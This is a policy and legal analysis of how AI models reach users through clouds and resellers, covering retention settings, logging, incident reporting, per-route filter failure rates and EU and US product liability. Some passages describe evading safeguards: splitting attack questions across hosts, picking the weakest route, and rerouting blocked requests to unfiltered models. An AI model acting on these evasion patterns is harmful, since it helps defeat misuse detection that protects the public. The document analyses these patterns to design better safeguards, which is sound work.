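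Anthropic's response to a second criticism is better evidence that something is lost between developer and deployer. After Claude and three other chatbots declined to recommend candidates, NPR's own reporters got them to list those who suited a voter's stated preferences. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic defended Claude's lists as answers to the criteria in the prompts, but also said it had recently updated the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve responses to such requests. Those instructions are part of Claude.ai, so a newspaper that builds an election guide on Claude through Bedrock has to write its own, and it may not know that Anthropic thought the model needed them.

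Testers have had to choose between interfaces before. In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and others tried five models on voters' questions, and Fortune (2024) reported that all five failed to varying degrees. The organisers used the models' developer interfaces. They acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites, but pointed out that the chatbots and other AI services rely on the developer interfaces.

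Both interfaces are worth testing. A downstream provider builds its product on the developer interface, so the organisers' results were relevant to it. Someone who wants to predict what a voter will read on Claude.ai should test Claude.ai. A single error rate for both interfaces combined is of limited use for either purpose.

### Features and settings that differ by cloud

A cloud may offer a new feature later than the developer does, or not at all. According to AWS, Claude Platform on AWS gets new features on the same day as Anthropic's own API, while Bedrock gets them when AWS integrates them. If Anthropic announced a new check for malicious instructions hidden in web pages, a software company using Bedrock might read the announcement and wrongly assume it had the check.

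Anthropic lists server-side fallback, in which the server passes a request on to another model, among the features missing on Microsoft Foundry. On Foundry, the customer's software has to do this. Its absence doesn't switch off any filter, but a programmer in a hurry could write a substitute that sends every blocked request to another company's cheap model with no comparable classifier, unintentionally undoing the block.

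Some gaps are only an inconvenience because the customer finds out about them at once. When Anthropic offers a model on Foundry both with and without Azure hosting, a customer who accepts the default settings gets the Azure-hosted version. This version lacks features such as code execution and the newer kinds of web search, and a request that uses one of them returns an error.

Bedrock customers can have the wrong retention setting without getting an error. Each setting applies only in the AWS region where the customer made it, and in regions the customer hasn't configured, AWS applies the model's default. Suppose a bank chooses `none` in Frankfurt, and one of its teams later starts using the Stockholm region. If the team picks a model whose default allows AWS to keep prompts, AWS may keep them, although the bank believes it has zero data retention everywhere. With Fable 5.1, the team would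 get an error instead.

AWS suggests an organisation-wide policy to enforce zero retention, but its sample policy appears to leave this gap open. The policy stops staff from choosing any setting other than `none`, but it doesn't set `none` in regions where nobody has chosen a setting. The bank would still have to configure every region or block the ones it doesn't use.

Two other details could mislead a careful customer. Project settings apply to only one of Bedrock's two interfaces, so a request sent through the other follows the account's setting, even if the programmer considers it part of a stricter project. Setting the `store` parameter to false also doesn't guarantee zero retention, because for some models AWS may still keep a copy for safety review, and the customer cannot retrieve it.

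Since deletion protects privacy and storage helps to detect misuse, a wrong setting in either direction is a leak for somebody.

### Logs in several places

An investigator who wanted a complete record of one attacker's use of Claude might have to ask Anthropic, Amazon, Google and several deployers, because each holds only part of it and some attackers spread their requests among them. In February 2026, Anthropic said three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so they could train their own models on its answers. Some of the accounts belonged to networks that distributed requests across Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms, so closing one account or route did not stop the rest.

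Anthropic found these campaigns, so they don't show that dividing traffic among hosts defeats detection. But such an account would leave out any campaign that stayed hidden. The campaign described here was also very large, and an attacker with a narrower aim needs far fewer requests. Someone planning a cyberattack could ask one host how a particular piece of network equipment handles passwords, a second how to scan for that equipment, and a third to debug a half-written program. Each question looks like ordinary work for a network engineer, and no host receives all three.

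Pooling everyone's prompts would solve this, but most customers would refuse. The companies could instead exchange signs of misuse, such as payment details that recur on fraudulent accounts or the technical pattern of an attack. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Sharing these signs works best against attackers who reuse accounts, cards or tools, but would do little to detect one who asks three innocent-looking questions from three unconnected accounts.

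### Resellers outside every contract

An unofficial reseller opens accounts with a developer or a cloud, often under false names, and resells the access. Its customers may live where the developer doesn't sell, lack an accepted means of payment or want a lower price. One of the networks Anthropic described in February managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests of companies copying Claude with those of unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to spot.

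If the reseller really passes requests to Claude, the safeguards in the weights and the host's classifiers still work, but the safeguards that depend on knowing the customer fail. The host sees the reseller's account rather than the person behind it, so it can't check that person's identity or location. If the host suspends the account, the reseller moves its customers to another one. The reseller can also read every prompt and answer, whatever retention terms the host has promised.

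The reseller may also not be selling Claude at all. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 paper by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, identified 17 of these services, which it calls shadow APIs, in use in 187 academic papers. It then audited three of them against the official services. Performance differed by up to 47%, and about 46% of the tests designed to identify a model from its answers failed to confirm the advertised model. Unlike the comparisons of official hosts, this audit also measured safety, and it found the services' safety behaviour unpredictable. Three services are a small sample of a large market, but researchers had used these three for published work.

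A deployer can end up on such a route by accident. A small software company that buys cheap access from a website may believe it has found a discount on Claude, and the bank that buys its chatbot cannot easily tell. The bank could ask for proof that the software company has an account with Anthropic or an authorised cloud. It could also audit the chatbot with the test that Gao and colleagues devised, using an official route as the reference. The audit fee would be small compared with the risk of sending customers' payment records to an unknown company.

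### Whether news of an incident reaches the developer

A warning about a fault needs to go back along the same chain. If the retailer discovers that its recruitment tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men, and the fault lies in the model, only the developer can correct the original weights. Other companies that have built tools on the model would also want to know.

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the retailer will have to tell the vendor about a serious incident, and the vendor will have to tell a national authority. The Act does not require either of them to tell the cloud or the developer. Yet the developer of a model with systemic risk must also report serious incidents, and it can report only those it knows about.

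There is little data on how often reports name the company that supplied the model. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and compared 1,901 of them with the companies' filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. For half of these incidents, the company had never disclosed that type of risk to investors. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%.

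In the main analysis, Allmendinger and colleagues linked each incident to the company that provided or deployed the whole system. As a check, they also counted upstream providers, such as the developer of a general-purpose model inside another company's product. This added 53 incidents, for a total of 1,954. Alphabet, Google's parent, accounted for 11 of them, Meta for 10 and Amazon for 7.

The 53 incidents make up less than 3% of the total, but upstream models may play a part in more. The count includes only incidents that the upstream link brought into the sample, and companies that don't file with the regulator, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are missing. The databases also depend on press coverage, and an article about a shop's rude chatbot may not mention whose model it used. The study did not measure how often an incident report names the upstream supplier, or whether the supplier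 ever receives the report.

One of its results does fit the idea that knowledge gets lost further down the chain. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 58% of incidents in which they provided the AI system, but before only 24% of those in which they just deployed it. Deployers may know less about what can go wrong, but Allmendinger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that deployers cover AI under general warnings about defective products.

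For now, journalists and campaign groups do part of this work. After the voting tests, Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. But reporters test famous chatbots and are unlikely to examine a recruitment tool that one retailer uses to hire shop staff.

Each response from Microsoft Foundry carries two identifiers, one for Anthropic's systems and one for Azure's. A customer who reports a problem can quote both so that each company can find the request, and other routes could copy this system. The identifiers are of no use if nobody has kept the text. Anthropic recommends that Foundry customers log their activity on at least a rolling 30-day basis. A vendor with its own logs could attach the prompt and the answer to its report, after removing personal data.

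The simplest remedy is a clause in each contract. The vendor would agree to report faults in the model to the cloud, and the cloud would agree to pass those reports to the developer within a fixed number of days. But reports can get lost at each step. If each of three companies passed on half the reports it received, for example, one in eight would reach the developer. A direct channel from the vendor to the developer would therefore be better.

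### The average route and the weakest one

How much a leak matters depends partly on whether people can choose their route. In an example with invented figures, three routes carry 60%, 30% and 10% of a model's traffic, and harmful requests divide among them in the same proportions.

| Route | Share of traffic | Harmful requests let through | Number let through, out of a million harmful requests on all routes |
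|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | 600 |
| B | 30% | 0.5% | 1,500 |
| C | 10% | 5% | 5,000 |
| All three | 100% | 0.71% | 7,100 |

The average is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.71%. Someone free to choose a route can use C, where the rate is 5%, about seven times the average and fifty times the rate on A. If attempts were independent, they would need about 20 attempts on C for one success, against about 1,000 on A.

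The average is the right figure for harm that people don't seek out. A voter who asks about a registration deadline doesn't choose a chatbot for its errors, so the number of misled voters depends on how many use each route and how often each one fails. This is a reason to give hosts duties that grow with their traffic, such as measuring failures, reporting the totals and correcting the faults that affect the most people. In this example, those duties would also make route C the priority, because bringing C down to 0.5% would cut the average to 0.26%, while eliminating every failure on A would only cut it to 0.65%.

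The average and the rate on the weakest route differ most when that route carries little traffic. If C carried one request in a thousand, it would add only 0.005 percentage points to the average, and an authority that monitored the average would have no reason to investigate C. An attacker could still use C, where the rate would be 5%. The assumption about traffic would also fail, because people with harmful aims would move to C once they heard of it. If all of them moved, the average for harmful requests would rise to 5% even if no filter changed.

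For deliberate misuse with grave consequences, such as help with a biological weapon, the 5% figure is therefore a reason to set a minimum standard that every host, however small, must meet. It is also a reason to require the developer to test each route separately and stop supplying any host that stays below the standard. A small host would pay nearly as much for good classifiers as a large one, and some small hosts would leave the market. That is a reason to limit the minimum to the gravest harms, and perhaps to let small hosts use classifiers that the developer runs, but it is a poor reason to exempt them, since an attacker needs only one weak host.

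A deployer needs the figure for its own route, not the average or the worst one. The bank's customers get the model through whichever host the bank has picked. If the bank is on route C and the developer publishes only the 0.71%, the bank will underestimate its risk by a factor of seven and may not add its own filter. The developer should give deployers a result for each route, with the date and the exact version it tested.

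The developer can best produce these figures, because it can send the same forbidden prompts to every official host and reserve the right to do so in its contracts. It would have to use an ordinary customer's account so that the host couldn't treat the test differently from other traffic. The results would still leave out unofficial resellers. To test those, the developer would have to find them and buy access.

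## Who pays when the model causes harm

The AI Act's duties apply before anyone is hurt. An authority can fine a developer for poor documentation even if its model has never injured anybody, and the fine does not go to victims. Anyone injured by a model has to claim compensation under liability law. A company may owe that compensation even if it met all its duties before the sale.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, will replace the main EU law for such claims, which dates from 1985. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text set the start date a day later, but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected it.

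Member states have to write a directive into their own law, and some may be late. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a post on an Austrian small-business blog, that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. A directive alone cannot normally impose duties on a private company, so Austrian victims may have to rely on the old law for a while. Courts must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

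### Software as a product

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), as approved by lawmakers, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the recitals, software is a product whether it runs on a phone or in a cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

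The recitals do not mention general-purpose models. A hosted model is software that runs on request, so it probably qualifies as a product. Published weights are a harder case, because the recitals class "the mere source code of software" as information, which is not a product. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt anyway. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for defects in the software, and the software's author is not.

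Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. They cannot claim for purely financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy. The Directive therefore does not help a job applicant whom the recruitment tool ranked unfairly, or a bank customer who lost money by following a chatbot's advice. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan makes the client bear any losses its own agent causes.

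For those losses, victims have to use contract law, data protection law or national rules that usually require proof of fault. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament are split over bringing such rules back. The gaps that the withdrawal left, and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain, were also the subject of an interview with the Italian MEP Brando Benifei by Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

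A toy manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. A software maker often cannot, because it keeps control of its product for as long as it can supply updates. It is liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. Its control also extends to parts and changes that it authorises another company to supply, so a developer that allows a cloud to compress its model may be liable for defects the compression causes.

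### Which companies a victim can sue

| Company | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its product was defective, even if the fault lay in a component that it built in or allowed |
| Component manufacturer | Its component was defective and made the whole product defective |
| Importer and authorised representative | The manufacturer of the product or component is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment service, such as a warehouse that packs and ships | The manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there |
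| Distributor | The victim cannot identify any of the companies above in the EU, and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month |
| Online platform | As for a distributor, if an average consumer would think that the platform or a trader under its control was the seller |

The importer and the representative are liable alongside the manufacturer, so a victim does not have to sue in California first. A firm that represents an American developer under the AI Act may not have expected this risk.

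A cloud that hosts a model could fall into several of these rows. The Directive counts software as a product and, unlike the AI Act, defines a distributor as anyone in the supply chain who makes a product available. A cloud that only resells a model is therefore probably a distributor, but it can avoid liability by naming the developer's representative. If the cloud was the first to offer an American model in the EU, it may be the importer, which cannot avoid liability this way. If it sells the model under its own brand, or substantially modifies it without the developer's consent, it counts as a manufacturer.

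Running the model may also make the cloud provider a component manufacturer. The Directive treats a digital service as a component if a product needs it to perform one of its functions, as a navigation system needs live traffic data. An app that sends every question to a hosted model depends on the cloud at least as much. The recitals exclude internet access from this rule but do not exclude hosting.

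*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that cloud providers and other commercial distributors of open-weight models would be liable for foreseeable harm from inadequate safeguards. This liability is right for a cloud that rebrands or alters the model, and perhaps for one that runs it, but it should not extend to a cloud that only distributes the model and promptly names the supplier.

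### What the victim must prove

The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. That is difficult when the evidence is inside a company's systems, so a court can order the defendant to disclose the evidence it has once the claim is plausible. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to comply, if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. The court presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes.

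Another presumption is especially well suited to AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. According to the recitals, the victim need not explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The European Union gave victims a right to disclosure of evidence only from the defendant, so a victim who sues the maker of an app may be unable to get the cloud provider's logs without suing the provider too. With zero data retention, the provider may have no record of the conversation, so the victim should save a copy from the app.

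### A health app with the filter switched off

Suppose a Portuguese company sells a health app built on an American developer's model, which it rents through a cloud. The cloud has a filter that blocks advice on combining medicines, but the company switched it off because it also blocked many harmless questions. A woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether she can use ibuprofen for back pain. The app tells her she can, and she suffers internal bleeding that costs her €200,000 in treatment and lost earnings.

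All three companies might first argue that the app supplied information, not a defective product. The Court of Justice accepted a similar argument under the old rules in 2021, when it held that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The woman could reply that the app is software, that it produced this answer for her, and that the defect is the missing safety check. Her argument seems stronger because the new Directive covers harm that software causes when it runs, but the Court of Justice may have to decide the question.

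Her best claim is against the app maker. It is the app's manufacturer, it chose to remove the filter, and it is also liable for defects in the components it built in. A warning to consult a doctor would not make an unsafe app safe, although a court could reduce her compensation if she had been negligent. An app that advises individual patients on medicines may also be a medical device. If the company ignored the safety rules for such devices, the court would presume that the app was defective.

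To claim against **the developer**, the injured person would have to show that the model itself was defective. A component manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the fault lies in the design of the finished product, so the developer would blame the app maker's decision to remove the filter. That defence is good if the developer's documentation warned against medical use without extra safeguards. It is much weaker if the developer advertised the model for health apps or knew that it often made this mistake.

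The dates may also cause a problem. If the app went on sale in January 2027, the new rules cover it, but if the developer had placed the model on the market in November 2026, the developer could argue that the old rules apply to the model. Lawyers disagreed about whether the old rules covered software at all.

A cloud provider sued as a distributor could avoid liability by naming the developer's representative. If it were sued as a component manufacturer, it could argue that its filter worked and that its customer had turned it off. The claimant might answer that customers should not be able to turn off a filter for dangerous medical advice, but a hospital may have good reasons to do so.

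The result depends heavily on what happened to the filter:

| What happened | Claim against the app maker | Claim against the developer | Claim against the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app maker switched the filter off | Strong | Weak, unless the model was itself defective | Weak |
| A cloud update disabled it without notice | Strong | Weak, unless the model was itself defective | Strong, if hosting counts as a component |
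| It was on but missed the answer | Strong | Depends on how often the model makes the mistake | Depends on what the filter was meant to block |

The app maker is liable in every version because it is responsible for the whole product. If more than one company is liable, each owes her the full €200,000, though she can collect it only once. Whoever pays can seek a contribution from the others under national law.

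### Sellers and component makers in American law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Under the traditional rule, any business that sells a product is strictly liable if a defect injures someone, so a victim can sue the shop as well as the manufacturer. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026) suggests this "chain-of-distribution" liability as a useful model for AI. Many states now protect an innocent shop if the victim can sue the manufacturer, which brings them closer to the European order.

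Courts disagree about whether Amazon is a seller when another company sells through its marketplace. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that exploded, because it had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it. In *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), which involved a toddler who swallowed a battery from a remote control, the Supreme Court of Texas held that Amazon was not a seller because it had never held title to the product. A cloud that bills for a model and runs it looks like a seller under the California court's reasoning. The Texas test is harder to apply because nobody passes title to a hosted model.

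A component supplier has more protection. Under the usual American doctrine, the supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. Someone who sells a sound general-purpose part does not have to check every product that contains it.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

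The leading case on a model supplier's liability is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI app, and also Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to a chatbot on the app and died by suicide. She alleged that the app's founders had first built the underlying model while working at Google, and that Google Cloud later supplied the processors that ran it. Google answered that it had neither made nor distributed the app and was only an investor and service provider.

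On 21 May 2025 the court let most of the claims proceed. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, it held that Google could be liable as a component manufacturer because Garcia had alleged that Google contributed technology to the app's design and "substantially participated in integrating its models". The court treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from its defects, such as the lack of age checks, and not from the ideas it expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) places the ruling in a line of cases, beginning with social media, in which judges have rejected the argument that software is always a service.

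In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the American law professor Eric Goldman fears that any developer who lets others build on its model could become strictly liable for what they build. Developers might then sell only their own products, making the market even more concentrated. He also thinks that nobody can separate a defect in a chatbot from the words it produces. That objection would apply to the health app, whose defect is hard to tell apart from the dangerous sentence.

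The ruling need not reach developers as broadly as he fears. The court relied on allegations that Google had helped to build and integrate this particular model, whereas a developer with thousands of API customers knows little about most of their products. Garcia's lawyer also read the ruling broadly, saying in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* that Google could be liable for supplying digital infrastructure. But the court considered more than rented processors, so the ruling is weak support for suing a cloud provider that supplies nothing else.

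At that stage, a court must assume that the allegations are true. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether they were.

Newer lawsuits mostly concern a developer's own chatbot, so they reveal little about who pays when a model is sold through a cloud. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. California sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*).

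Blycha and colleagues cite two older decisions that are more useful for companies further down the chain. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a claim proceed that the vendor of an AI screening tool had acted as the employer's agent. A rejected applicant may therefore be able to sue the vendor of a recruitment tool as well as the retailer.

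Cloud providers may also try to defend themselves with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that others provide. A judge in California relied on it to dismiss a claim over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's app store, though the plaintiffs may amend their complaint (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). A cloud provider that runs a model has a weaker defense than an app store because its own computers generate the harmful answer.

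Congress could replace some of this case law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and make their developers liable for defective design and inadequate warnings. Companies that deploy a system would be liable mainly if they substantially modified or misused it.

### What contracts can shift

The companies in the chain settle by contract who bears much of the final cost. Cloud terms typically make the customer responsible for what it puts into a model and how it uses the answers. They also require the customer to follow the developer's usage policy, so the maker of the health app may have promised the developer, through its cloud contract, to have a professional review medical advice. If it broke that promise, it would struggle to recover money from the developer or the cloud provider, and it might have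 to reimburse them for claims its app caused.

Clouds and developers also offer indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses from certain claims. For generative AI, these mostly concern copyright, so they would not cover the woman's hospital bill. They also often have conditions. When Microsoft extended its copyright indemnity to customers of its Azure OpenAI service in 2023, it required them to keep certain safeguards, such as content filters, in place. A customer that switches off a filter can therefore lose the indemnity as well as the filter's protection.

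Caps on liability may matter more. Suppose a cloud update had disabled the filter, and a court found the cloud provider and the app maker equally responsible. The app maker pays the woman €200,000 and asks the cloud provider for €100,000. If their contract caps the provider's liability at a year's fees, and those fees are €30,000, the app maker may recover only that amount. The Directive expressly allows a company to waive its right to a contribution from a small software maker whose software it uses. It has no such rule for suppliers as large as Amazon, so national law decides whether their caps are valid.

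None of these terms binds the injured woman. The Directive forbids any contract that limits a company's liability to a victim, and member states may not cap compensation either. A contract also cannot transfer a public duty. A developer can pay a cloud to keep logs, but the Commission would still fine the developer for breaching its own duties under the AI Act.

Gardhouse and colleagues warn that software companies have sometimes left their users to manage risks that the users could not control. A large cloud's contract could do the same to an app maker, because the app maker probably has to accept the cloud's standard terms. The app maker may then have to pay for a fault in a filter that it could neither inspect nor repair.

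### Whether every company should owe the full amount

The best argument for joint liability is that the app maker may be unable to pay. Character.AI, once worth more than a billion dollars, entered bankruptcy in October 2026, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Suppose a court awards a woman €200,000 and finds the app maker 80% responsible and the cloud 20%, but the app maker is bankrupt. With joint liability, the cloud pays her the full €200,000 and cannot recover the app maker's €160,000 share. If each company owed only its own share, she would get €40,000.

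Joint liability also spares the victim from working out who did what. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes an "accountability horizon", a term from earlier research for how little companies can see beyond their own contractual partners. A patient can see even less of the supply chain. Joint liability also gives cloud providers a reason to ask what their customers are building and whether they are insured, since the providers might have to pay for those customers' failures.

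The objection is that a company may pay for choices it did not make. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the risks of a general-purpose model depend on its use, so rules should focus on uses. On that view, the health app's maker should bear most of the cost. Blycha and colleagues add that strict liability for AI agents could deter companies from using them if the companies have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Large suppliers could respond by refusing small customers or charging them more.

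The Directive answers much of this objection, because a component manufacturer is liable only if its own component was defective. A developer has a defence if its model was sound but the app built on it was badly designed, and a cloud that only distributes the model can avoid liability by naming its supplier. Joint liability then applies only to companies that each contributed a defect or are responsible for the whole product. If one of them is bankrupt, it is fairer for the others to bear the loss than for an injured patient to do so, because a company can choose its customers, buy insurance and adjust its prices.
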